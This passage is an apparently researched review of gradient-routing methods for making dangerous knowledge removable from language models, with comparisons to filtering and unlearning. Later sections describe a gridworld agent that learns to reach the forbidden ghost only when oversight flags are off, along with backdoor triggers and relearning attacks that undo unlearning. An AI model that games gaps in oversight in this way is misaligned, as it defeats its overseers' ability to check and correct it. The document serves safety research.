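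Spanish stories mostly produced larger relative gradients in the removable weights than in the ordinary ones, and English stories did the opposite. The removable weights also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. The evidence from the ordinary weights is weaker, because their gradients from Spanish were almost as large as those from English. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of a gradient may matter more than its size.

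Another explanation comes from the two-weight model, where an unlabelled example gives a and b exactly the same gradient, yet b still absorbs part of the capability because b reduces the error that trains a. Absorption can therefore occur even when the ordinary weights receive large gradients, and gradient sizes alone cannot establish how strong it is. The measurement also comes from a model trained with complete labels, so it shows where gradients go once the removable weights have specialized, but not whether those weights specialize when many labels are missing.

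Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, found indirect evidence in models trained on Wikipedia with biology as the forget subject. They used SGTM for between 0% and 100% of the training steps, deleted no weights, and measured the distances between the models' representations of different subjects. More SGTM moved biology away from all other subjects. It also moved medicine, chemistry and environmental science away from the remaining subjects, a quarter to a third as far, although SGTM treats all articles outside biology alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the removable weights absorbed the unlabelled biology in the related articles. For the same amount of forgetting, two of the three unlearning methods they then tried did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the most separated models as in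 the model trained without SGTM.

Roland and colleagues' modular method also outperformed filtering when half the labels were missing, but they list a direct test of absorption as an open question.

### Harmless examples with a forget label

When a classifier flags harmless documents, filtering and SGTM both lose useful training. Shilov and colleagues tested this in the bilingual setting by varying the share of Spanish stories labelled Spanish and the share of English stories wrongly labelled Spanish. They always kept 10% of the English stories, correctly labelled, as retain data.

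SGTM had the higher Spanish loss at most combinations of error rates. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier found 40–80% of the Spanish, and filtering could match it only when the classifier found all the Spanish. SGTM's English loss was also higher at most combinations. This gap was largest for nearly perfect classifiers and shrank as the classifier got worse, partly because false alarms also harm filtering. Each model made one pass through its data, so every English story that the filter wrongly removed shortened the filtered model's training.

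### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second main experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. The forget set consisted of the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The team treated a random 10% of the other articles as labelled retain data and the rest as unlabelled. They added no artificial errors, because labels for whole articles are already imperfect. An article on medicine may explain much biology. Some of the random retain articles probably contained biology too, and SGTM would have trained it directly into the ordinary weights.

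The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they processed more of the remaining text.

Losses are hard to interpret on their own, so the team converted them into compute. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to training compute. Each penalty below is the percentage of compute an ordinary model could save and still match the method's loss. A negative penalty means the ordinary model would need extra compute.

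| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The SGTM model had the highest biology loss, and the increase was spread across many tokens instead of coming from a few extreme ones. On related subjects, its loss fell between those of the two filtered models. Shilov and colleagues see this as a sign that the SGTM model learned some medicine and chemistry, which the strict filter excludes, but less of the biology in those articles than the weakly filtered model did. That is plausible, but their tests did not separate the biology in medical articles from the rest of the medicine. Results were similar when they removed military and warfare articles instead.

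The paper gives the penalty to general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others, but both figures describe the same gap in loss. One passage attributes the 6% to the extra computation needed for masking, although the team calculated it from losses, not running times. The one-percentage-point difference is probably within the method's error anyway. The weak filter freed only 3.7% of the training for other subjects, yet the conversion gives it a 10% gain. Either learning biology interferes with learning other things, or the conversion curve is imprecise.

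The claim that SGTM offers a better trade-off than filtering also needs some qualification. SGTM has a higher biology loss at any given general loss, but it takes longer to reach that general loss. The weakly filtered model reached SGTM's final general loss soon after step 8,500 of 9,689 and kept improving. By the end of training, it was better than SGTM at general knowledge and slightly better at biology, so a developer would have to decide whether improving general knowledge or limiting biology knowledge matters more.

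Deletion also explains only part of SGTM's high biology loss. The model already had an 85% penalty on biology before any weights were deleted, presumably because labelled articles could train only 64 neurons and one attention head per layer. Much of the biology was never learned. In another version, the team enlarged the region to 256 neurons and let biology articles also update the token embeddings and some output weights. The biology penalty was then 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version removes less biology but is better evidence of localization, because the model had the knowledge until the developer deleted it.

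### Relearning biology

A high loss after deletion might only mean that the knowledge is hidden. The team therefore fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model:

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

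RMU, the scrambling method, is short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It fine-tunes a few layers of a finished model to minimize

E_forget ‖φ(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖φ(t) − φ₀(t)‖²

where φ(t) is the model's internal activity for token t at a chosen layer, φ₀(t) is the activity before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the activity for forget text towards a meaningless direction, and the second keeps the activity for other text as it was. Later layers can no longer make use of the forget text, but much of the knowledge seems to remain in the weights. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, found that it can return even without relevant training data. They applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open language model, which lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from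 83.2% to 44.1%. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, with the life-science material taken out, the score was back up to 78.3%.

SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU is therefore over a weak baseline, and SGTM has no clear advantage over filtering. It took as long to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model, although it started from a higher biology loss, and that lead disappeared after 150 steps. It took 25 steps longer than the weakly filtered model, but all the step counts are multiples of 25, so the difference may be a single interval between measurements.

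SGTM's resistance to relearning might also come from general damage, since a worse model could be slower to learn anything. To test this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with filtered models from earlier in training, at steps 8,500 and 8,000, when their general loss was slightly higher than SGTM's final loss. SGTM then lost its small lead over the weakly filtered model, needing about as many steps to relearn, and it led the strictly filtered model for only about the first 100 steps. General damage therefore does not explain why SGTM resists relearning far better than RMU. SGTM's biology loss also fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, before the two converged. The team concludes that SGTM removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially and the rest more deeply.

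How much data a model needs to relearn removed knowledge depends heavily on the test. In Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Applying RMU on top of filtering raised the number of tokens needed by a factor of about 1.5. Glarou and Jaggi got a much larger increase by altering gradients in a different way. After every 50 steps of training on the filtered text, they took one step that raised the loss on removed medical documents, and relearning then took about 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. They did not test SGTM, but their result shows that a training method can make a model more resistant to relearning than filtering does.

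### Small models and proxy subjects

These experiments use biology and Spanish as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, but both are much more common in the training data than dangerous knowledge is likely to be. The models are also too small to test meaningfully for dangerous capabilities, so all the evidence is about loss. Filtering has at least some evidence from larger models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance, while preserving useful capabilities.

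Jin and colleagues tested SGTM's masking rule on a model that had already learned biology. They added removable parts to Intern-S2, a large finished model that scored 83.4% on the biology test, and trained it further with masked gradients. After they deleted the new parts, it still scored 68.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. A variant that switched off the new parts on general text, as SGTM does, scored 70.2%. Masking can stop new forget data from changing the ordinary weights, but it does not erase what those weights already contain. The result is therefore weak evidence about SGTM applied from the start of training, but it is consistent with Cloud and colleagues' failed attempt to add routing to an existing model.

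Even if the knowledge were completely removed from a model, a user could still supply it in a prompt. Models trained on filtered data have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM models to share it, so they recommend SGTM only as one safeguard among several.

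## Removable modules for dual-use knowledge

Some knowledge is dangerous if misused but essential to certain users. A vaccine laboratory, for instance, needs a model that understands virology, but the developer may not want to offer that model to everyone. The developer could train a separate model on filtered data for each kind of customer, but this would multiply the cost. Roland and colleagues propose a cheaper method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which gives a model several removable regions, one per subject, so the developer can switch each subject on or off after a single training run.

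### How GRAM trains its modules

Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM adds several small blocks, called modules, beside it and sums the outputs:

h_out = E₀(h) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

Here h is the layer's input, E₀ is the general block, which is always on, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The label on each batch of text determines which modules are on and which weights learn:

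| Batch | Modules on | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Virology | The virology module always, the general weights with probability p |
| General text | Usually none, but one random module with probability q | All weights in use |

The general weights are all the weights outside the modules. In the main experiment p was 0.5, so the general weights were frozen for about half of the specialist batches. In the two-weight model from the section on gradient routing, updating the ordinary weight a on only half of the labelled examples would put a third of the capability in a and two thirds in the removable weight b. A smaller p would isolate the subject better, but the general weights would learn less.

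Switching on random modules during training on general text prepares the model to work with any combination of modules. In tests on children's stories, GRAM without this step predicted general stories much worse when a module was on. But when a random module was on for every general batch, the general weights came to depend on the modules and did badly without them.

### The compute ratio

Like Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues convert losses into training compute. Their reference is an ordinary model of the same size, the baseline, which they train on all the data, and they fit a curve to its loss on each subject. The compute ratio of another model is then

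CR = (baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss) / (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss)

For example, suppose the baseline's loss on virology is proportional to s^(−0.1) after s steps and ends at 3.00. A model with a loss of 3.10 has a compute ratio of (3.00/3.10)¹⁰ = 0.72, because the baseline reached 3.10 after 72% of its training. A model with a loss below 3.00 has a ratio above 1.

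Much of any specialist text is ordinary English, so a model that has never been trained on virology can still score well above zero. A ratio of 0.72 therefore does not mean that the model has 72% of the baseline's knowledge of virology.

### Children's stories

The first test used a model with 26 million parameters and 2 million synthetic stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, got their own modules. There were three main rivals:

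- Data filtering trained five separate models, one on the other 44 topics alone and four on those topics plus one of the special ones.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) first trained a model on the 44 general topics and froze it. It then trained a small adapter for each special topic, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix: W + BA.
- MaxEnt started from a model trained on everything and fine-tuned it to make its predictions on unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.

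These are the average compute ratios. The last column gives the result of a relearning test with 128 stories per removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

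GRAM came close to filtering on every measure. Relearning undid nearly all of MaxEnt's removal. LoRA scored lowest on removed topics, but it also did worse on general stories because part of its fixed training budget went to the adapters. The ratio of the removed-topic score to the general-story score is between 0.81 and 0.82 for LoRA, GRAM and filtering.

The generated text also changed as expected. Given an opening about a strange whirring sound, the model with the alien module wrote about a small alien with big round eyes. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

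GRAM alters both the forward pass and the gradient, and a test with different values of p helps separate their effects. When the general weights learned from every specialist batch, the ratio on removed topics was 0.89, and relearning raised it to 0.97. When they learned from none, the ratio was 0.69, and relearning raised it to 0.78. Freezing the general weights was therefore necessary to match filtering. But it also lowered the ratio on retained topics from 1.04 to 0.88, so the gap between retained and removed topics grew only from 0.15 to 0.19. Much of the separation apparently comes from switching modules on and off in the forward pass.

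### Four dual-use subjects

The second test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. The general text included papers from other fields in the same format, so that a specialist module could not gain an advantage just by learning how papers are laid out.

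With correct labels, LoRA did about as well as GRAM, and both roughly matched filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Both also resisted relearning when trained on about half a million tokens per subject, whereas MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. On virology, the compute ratio was about 0.98 for GRAM with its virology module on and about 0.95 for LoRA with its adapter. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM and LoRA each used as much compute as one run.

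LoRA predictably removes subjects well. If the labels are correct, deleting its adapters leaves a model that never trained on the specialist data. In a test at 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters and LoRA's adapters as small blocks of neurons, and found that results depended mainly on the training method rather than the shape of the added parts. They also note that having little specialist data and making a single pass through it favours LoRA, which may lack the capacity for longer specialist training.

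Developers can also reduce a model's ability in a subject gradually. Multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 moved performance on its subject smoothly between the levels with the module off and fully on, while performance on general text stayed the same. LoRA adapters allowed this as well.

### Combined modules and missing labels

GRAM did better than LoRA in two tests. In the first, all four modules were on at once, although training had never used more than one at a time. GRAM performed as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone, while LoRA got worse in every category when its adapters were added together. GRAM's result supports Nardo's argument that one routed model could cover all 16 combinations of four subjects.

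The second test used 400-million-parameter models and removed half the labels. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, so their general weights learned the specialist subjects from it. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and updated all the weights. With all the specialist parts deleted, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, it was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the other two.

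This is good evidence that GRAM can handle missing labels, and absorption would explain it. But the measurement was taken after deleting all four modules together, so it doesn't show whether knowledge from unlabelled virology data ended up in the virology module or in one of the others. The team also had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the size of the baseline's block. In a post about the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues caution that the evidence for GRAM's advantages over LoRA comes from two isolated experiments, and that the advantages may not hold in general.

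### Relative gaps in larger models

The third test trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with the amount of training text scaled in proportion. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell and relearning recovered less.

This does not mean that larger models know less about the removed subjects. Each model is compared with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines are better. Suppose that loss still falls as s^(−0.1):

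| Model | Virology loss with the subject | Virology loss without it | Compute ratio without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.00 | 3.10 | 0.72 |
| Large | 2.50 | 2.65 | 0.56 |

With virology removed, the large model has the lower ratio, yet it still predicts virology text better than the small model does with virology included. Roland and colleagues confirm that their larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. In judging whether a model can help someone do harm, its absolute ability matters more than how far it trails a model trained on everything.

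The trend in relearning also needs careful interpretation, because the attack became relatively weaker as the models grew. The relearning sample stayed at about half a million tokens per subject while the training data grew a hundredfold, so the sample was equivalent to about 22% of the original text on each subject for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM performed unusually well on retained virology, probably because of a change in how the program added up gradients. Training at this scale sums the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller runs, gradients from general text mixed into the modules' updates, and the team compensated by showing the model specialist text three or four times as often. For the largest run, the team fixed the mixing but kept the extra specialist text. In a separate test at 200 million parameters,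 the fix alone raised the ratio on retained virology from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged.

### What GRAM still has to be tested on

All of GRAM's results measure how well models predict text. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a module stops a model from helping with a dangerous task. It is also unclear whether instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, would strengthen the separation or spread a module's knowledge into the general weights.

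Real labelling errors may also be harder to handle than randomly missing labels. A classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents than typical ones, and a module trained on typical virology papers might not absorb the knowledge in unusual ones.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company does not use GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so. The company, which collaborated on the research, has not tested GRAM on its largest models or in its production training process.

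### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be in place from the start of training. The method of Jin and colleagues, called REX, instead tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Two of the three models they tested have 256 experts per layer and use eight at a time. REX has five steps:

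1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text with masked gradients, as set out below.
3. During this training, add penalties that push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
4. Delete the new experts and apply RMU, the scrambling method, to clean up what remains.
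5. Put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model on instructions, and delete them again before public release.

The masking rule in step 2 is

hazardous text: update the new experts and the router
general text: update the original experts and the router, with the new experts switched off

All other weights stay frozen. The original experts therefore get no further training on hazardous text and must process general text on their own, so their hazardous knowledge should fade.

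The table gives accuracy in percent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%:

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After deleting the new experts | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| After deletion and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| After cleanup, with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
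| Fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

Putting the new experts back raises Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they hold much of the knowledge. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changes Intern-S2's score. But deleting the new experts removes only 16–35% of the original score above guessing, so the remaining experts still hold a great deal of knowledge. Most of the further drop comes from the cleanup.

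Fine-tuning with the new experts in place helps because much of what the model learns about the hazardous subject goes into them and is lost when they are removed. But someone who downloads the public model would not have those experts, so the row for fine-tuning without them is a better guide to what might happen after release. In that row, the scores return to between 55.7% and 64.6%, which is still lower than with RMU alone. Someone who trained the model on biology, which the fine-tuning data left out, would probably recover more of the knowledge.

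Deletion mainly lowers scores in neighbouring subjects. On MMLU, a broad exam, Qwen3.5's score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% after deletion and cleanup. Across the three models, biology and health make up 15% of the exam's questions but account for 57–75% of the drop. REX worked better on cybersecurity, where the models scored between 27.3% and 34.0% after fine-tuning and deletion. One of them, Gemma 4, fell from 71.4% to 53.6% on school maths, but later fine-tuning restored most of the loss.

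### Redirecting corrupted data

Added neurons can also help repair a model trained on bad data. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers whose training data included wrong labels or a trigger, a visual pattern that an attacker plants to force a particular answer. They assumed that the developer finds only some of the corrupted images. Retraining without those images is not enough, because the model can relearn the fault from the rest.

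REM first adds neurons to the trained network and makes the original part unlearn the corrupted images that the developer has found. It then trains the network on all the data again. Every known corrupted image uses the same fixed set of added neurons, and each other image uses its own random set. The shared set learns the corruption, and the developer deletes all the added neurons at the end.

In one test, with half the triggered images found, the trigger's success rate in the original part of the network fell from 99% to about 10%, the level of guessing. Schoepf and colleagues also scored each method by multiplying its accuracy on clean images by its accuracy on corrupted ones, judged against the correct labels. Across three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, the average score was 73.4% for REM and 48.5% for retraining without the known bad images. Redirection accounted for little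 of this difference, since a version that still suppressed the corruption but fine-tuned only on the remaining data, without redirecting anything, scored 69.8%.

### Sinks for individual sources

Masked gradients can fail to make a region safely removable if that region stays active for all the training data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found this in *Memorization Sinks* when they tried to confine the memorization of repeated stories to certain neurons. They let repeated stories update only those neurons, and all other stories update the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, and deleting the memorization neurons made it perform even worse.

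The general neurons had adapted to the memorization neurons. For example, if general text requires an output of 1 and a memorization neuron supplies 0.3, the general neurons learn to supply the other 0.7. Deleting the memorization neuron then drops the output to 0.7, even though that neuron never trained on general text.

An alternative, called memorization sinks, lets every story update the shared neurons. Each story also switches on its own fixed subset of sink neurons, while the rest stay off. Between repetitions of a story, other text partly overwrites what the shared neurons have memorized, but it disturbs the story's sinks much less often. Because the sinks retain the story, less error remains to train the shared neurons.

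In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models performed about as well on new stories as models trained the ordinary way. The method still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had inconsistent story identifiers, but it worked less well at 50%.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended this to about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer of their billion-parameter model contains 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. An article's title determines which 100 sinks it uses, so two articles have on average only 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in common. This lets a fixed pool of neurons serve millions of sources.

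To remove an article, the researchers switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most facts found only in the removed article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without it. In another test, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With the books' sinks off, the model relearned them no faster than a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method within ten steps. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

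Unlike GRAM, this method never blocks gradients from reaching the shared weights, so those weights can learn anything that appears in several sources. That is useful if a publisher wants a single article removed, but it would be a weakness for dangerous knowledge spread across many documents, unless the developer had grouped them as one source before training. Developers therefore have to anticipate what they may need to remove, and Ghosal and colleagues have not worked out how to handle removal requests that don't match the chosen sources.

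## A gridworld agent trained with partial oversight

Cloud and colleagues also tested gradient routing on a small agent trained by reinforcement learning. They aimed to change what the agent pursues rather than to remove knowledge. Unlike training on fixed text, this experiment has the added difficulty that the agent can see when its trainers will be unable to check what it did.

### The diamond and the ghost

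The agent moves one square at a time on a 5 × 5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost in random positions. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one. The true reward is +1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost, and each step of delay discounts the reward by 3%.

The diamond's square and the ghost's square each have a flag, which is on with probability p, the oversight level. When the agent ends on one of these squares, the training program can detect which object it reached if that square's flag is on, but otherwise only that it reached one of them. The agent always sees the whole grid, including the flags.

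Cloud and colleagues compare this to grading maths, where it is easy to check every answer but harder to check the reasoning behind it. In practice, labels may be missing mainly for certain kinds of task or for the hardest ones, and a model could learn to behave differently on those. The flags represent an extreme case, in which the agent can detect exactly when it will be checked.

### Why ordinary training teaches the agent to cheat

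Naive training gives a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost whose flag is on and +1 for reaching anything else. Suppose the ghost is 3 steps away and the diamond is 6. After discounting, the diamond is worth 0.97⁶ = 0.83, while the ghost is worth −0.91 if its flag is on and +0.91 if it is off. The best policy under this reward therefore avoids the ghost only when someone is checking.

A different reward for unidentified squares would not solve the problem. The diamond and the ghost produce the same label when their flags are off, so they must earn the same reward. If that reward is positive, the agent does best by going to the nearer one. If it is negative, the agent should avoid both, and if it is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer the diamond.

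Filtering drops every episode that ends on an unflagged square. This stops rewarding the agent for cheating, but the agent also never learns that walking to an unflagged ghost is wrong. The successful episodes that remain all end on flagged squares, so the agent's behaviour when both flags are off depends on how the network generalizes.

Cloud and colleagues also trained an oracle, which breaks the rules of the setting. It learns the type of every square it reaches but trains on only a random share p of the episodes. These are the rewards under each method:

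| Training | Flagged diamond | Flagged ghost | Unflagged diamond | Unflagged ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Filtering | +1 | −1 | Episode dropped | Episode dropped |
| Oracle, on a random share of episodes | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Routing | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

### Two experts and a gate

The routed agent earns +1 for visiting a ghost even when the ghost's flag is on, so it gains nothing by hiding the visit. Alex Turner, who supervised the work by Cloud and colleagues, described the strategy in a 2024 talk: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

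The first layer of the network contains two small subnetworks, or experts, D for the diamond and G for the ghost. A gate looks at the grid s and gives D a weight g between 0 and 1. The layer's output is

g · D(s) + (1 − g) · G(s)

and later layers turn this into probabilities for the four possible moves. Within the first layer, the update depends on how the episode ended:

| End of the episode | Expert that learns | Gate |
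|---|---|---|
| Flagged diamond | D | Learns to raise g |
| Flagged ghost | G | Learns to lower g |
| Anything else | Both | Ordinary update |

In the first two cases, stop-gradients block the path to the other expert and keep the reward from training the gate. The gate learns instead from an added loss, averaged over the episode's steps, of −log g if the agent reached the diamond and −log(1 − g) if it reached the ghost. After training, the developer sets g to 1, which switches G off.

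Unlabelled episodes get no routing, but the gate still divides the learning between the experts. If g is 0.1 on an unlabelled trip to the ghost, the derivative of the output is 0.9 with respect to G and 0.1 with respect to D, so G receives a gradient nine times as large. A gate trained on a few labelled episodes can therefore direct much of the learning from unlabelled ghost-seeking to G as well, so some of the absorption in this experiment comes from the gate in the forward pass and not from masked gradients.

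Cloud and colleagues found that the agent needed both routing and a working gate. With the gate fixed at 0.5, routing made the experts specialize somewhat early in training, but on average the effect faded. With a working gate but no routing, the experts did not specialize reliably. The researchers suggest that early in training, routing protects the experts from a gate that is still poor at choosing between them.

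### Results at different levels of oversight

At low levels of oversight, down to 1%, the routed agent with G switched off earned much higher true rewards than agents from naive training or filtering. As expected, the naively trained agent cheated by going to the ghost whenever it was nearer than the diamond and its flag was off. Filtering did not find the best policy at any oversight level below 40%, no matter how long training continued.

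At 10% oversight, the oracle needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent, but with enough training it earned an average reward about 0.2 higher. The routed agent almost never headed for the ghost, but it would walk into a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Each collision turns a reward of +1 into −1, so collisions in about one episode in ten would explain the whole gap. Training rewarded the agent for reaching either square, so it had no reason to learn to go around the ghost.

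In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a different training algorithm, Cloud and colleagues tested agents on 100 difficult layouts where the ghost was nearer than the diamond and its flag was off. After training with 4% oversight, the routed agent reached the diamond 70% of the time. The naive agent never reached it, even after training with 50% oversight. An agent that trained with the oracle's advantage needed 20% of the episodes to match the routed agent with 4% oversight.

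### Stopping naive training early

*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment*, a forum post from April 2026, reports a replication that narrows this advantage. Naive training worked fairly well at first, but the agent's true reward peaked and then fell as the agent learned to exploit the gaps in oversight. The original comparison used naive agents trained well past this peak.

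To stop near the peak, the authors left some of the overseen episodes out of training as a holdout. They scored the agent on the holdout at regular intervals and kept the best-scoring version. With 1% oversight, for example, half of the overseen episodes could go to training and half to the holdout.

In eight runs at 1% oversight, this early stopping brought naive training almost level with routing, though naive training remained slightly worse because its peak was lower. The two methods were also mostly even at other levels of oversight, although the settings for early stopping were picked at random instead of tuned. That comparison is approximate because the results for routing were read off a graph in the original paper.

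Naive training may start well because the agent learns to avoid ghosts before it learns to use the flags. With 10% oversight, an agent that ignored the flags would expect 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.73 from the ghost in the earlier example, less than the 0.83 from the diamond. With 1% oversight, however, it would expect 0.98 × 0.91 = 0.89 from the ghost, so this explanation does not account for the good early performance at that level.

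Early stopping has its own weaknesses, which the authors acknowledge. A holdout uses up scarce labels, so the result depends more on which few episodes happen to have oversight. The holdout also has to represent the situations the agent will face later, which is hard to achieve when the agent can see the flags. If every flag in the holdout were on, an agent that behaved well only under oversight would get a perfect score. Early stopping could then succeed only if the score stopped improving before the agent began to cheat.

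A better holdout would include squares that look unflagged to the agent but whose type the developer knows, which is easy to arrange in a gridworld. With a more capable model, developers would have to make such checks indistinguishable from situations that really lack oversight.

### Scalable oversight or semi-supervised learning?

Cloud and colleagues present the experiment as a case of scalable oversight, which they define as using limited labels effectively to train a capable agent. *Interpreting Gradient Routing’s Scalable Oversight Experiment* argues that the experiment is closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward in only some episodes.

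The disagreement arises partly because the meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Cloud and colleagues cite, suggests semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a possible first step towards it. The paper proposes showing an agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes and testing whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) likewise describes the problem as training an agent with sparse human feedback.

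Later definitions emphasize the AI system's abilities more. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) still defines scalable oversight broadly, as supervising models effectively with limited resources, but lists potentially superhuman systems among the difficulties. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes the aim as keeping AI systems aligned with human intent even if they surpass human expertise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term for aligning models smarter than humans.

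In this newer sense, the main problem is that people may be unable to judge a model's work. One proposed solution is to have AI systems debate each other so that a human judge can spot errors. Another, weak-to-strong supervision, trains a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect answers and measures how far the strong model surpasses the weaker one. The gridworld does not test this problem, because its labels are always correct when they exist and people can easily tell a diamond from a ghost.

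"Semi-supervised" is therefore the more informative term today, although Cloud and colleagues' usage has a precedent in the 2016 paper. Their setting is harder than the test proposed there. That test provides a random 10% of rewards, so the agent cannot affect which episodes count, whereas the gridworld agent can see the flags and choose an unflagged square. The post describes the setting as semi-supervised learning with an agent that can game its oversight.

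The choice of name affects which alternatives researchers should compare with routing. The post suggests two from semi-supervised learning and related work, but does not test them:

- Train a separate model to predict rewards from the overseen episodes, then use its predictions as the reward in all the others. In the gridworld, this model would only have to learn that diamonds are good and ghosts are bad, so it could be a strong competitor.
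- Penalize the agent if its actions reveal whether the flags are on. This requires a way to estimate how strongly the actions depend on the flags, and the agent might learn to fool the estimator.

The post also suggests combining routing with weak-to-strong supervision, so that a strong model would learn from many imperfect labels and a few reliable ones.

### Steering the agent by switching experts

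Early stopping can produce an agent that usually goes to the diamond, but that agent has no setting that developers can change to redirect it. Developers can direct the routed agent towards the diamond by setting g to 1, or towards the ghost by setting g to 0. The replication does not challenge this result. It also found that routing reached significantly higher peak performance than naive training at some levels of oversight, though the advantage was much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

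Cloud and colleagues stress that the gridworld is simple and that switching off part of an agent may not leave coherent behaviour in general. They distinguish capabilities, such as finding the shortest path to a target, from dispositions, such as choosing one target over another. Reaching the ghost takes the same skills as reaching the diamond, so the experts seem to differ mainly in disposition. A cybersecurity researcher and a criminal hacker also share many skills, and Cloud and colleagues expect the disposition to do harm would be easier to isolate than the skills.

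Removing a disposition also leaves the remaining expert to handle situations in which the deleted one mostly controlled the agent. In the gridworld, these are mainly layouts where the ghost is nearer, and D usually still finds the diamond. A more complex agent might act unpredictably in such situations. Cloud and colleagues repaired their language models with a little more training after deletion, but training an agent further could bring back the unwanted disposition unless the developer used only reliably labelled data.

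## Routing reward hacking into removable parameters

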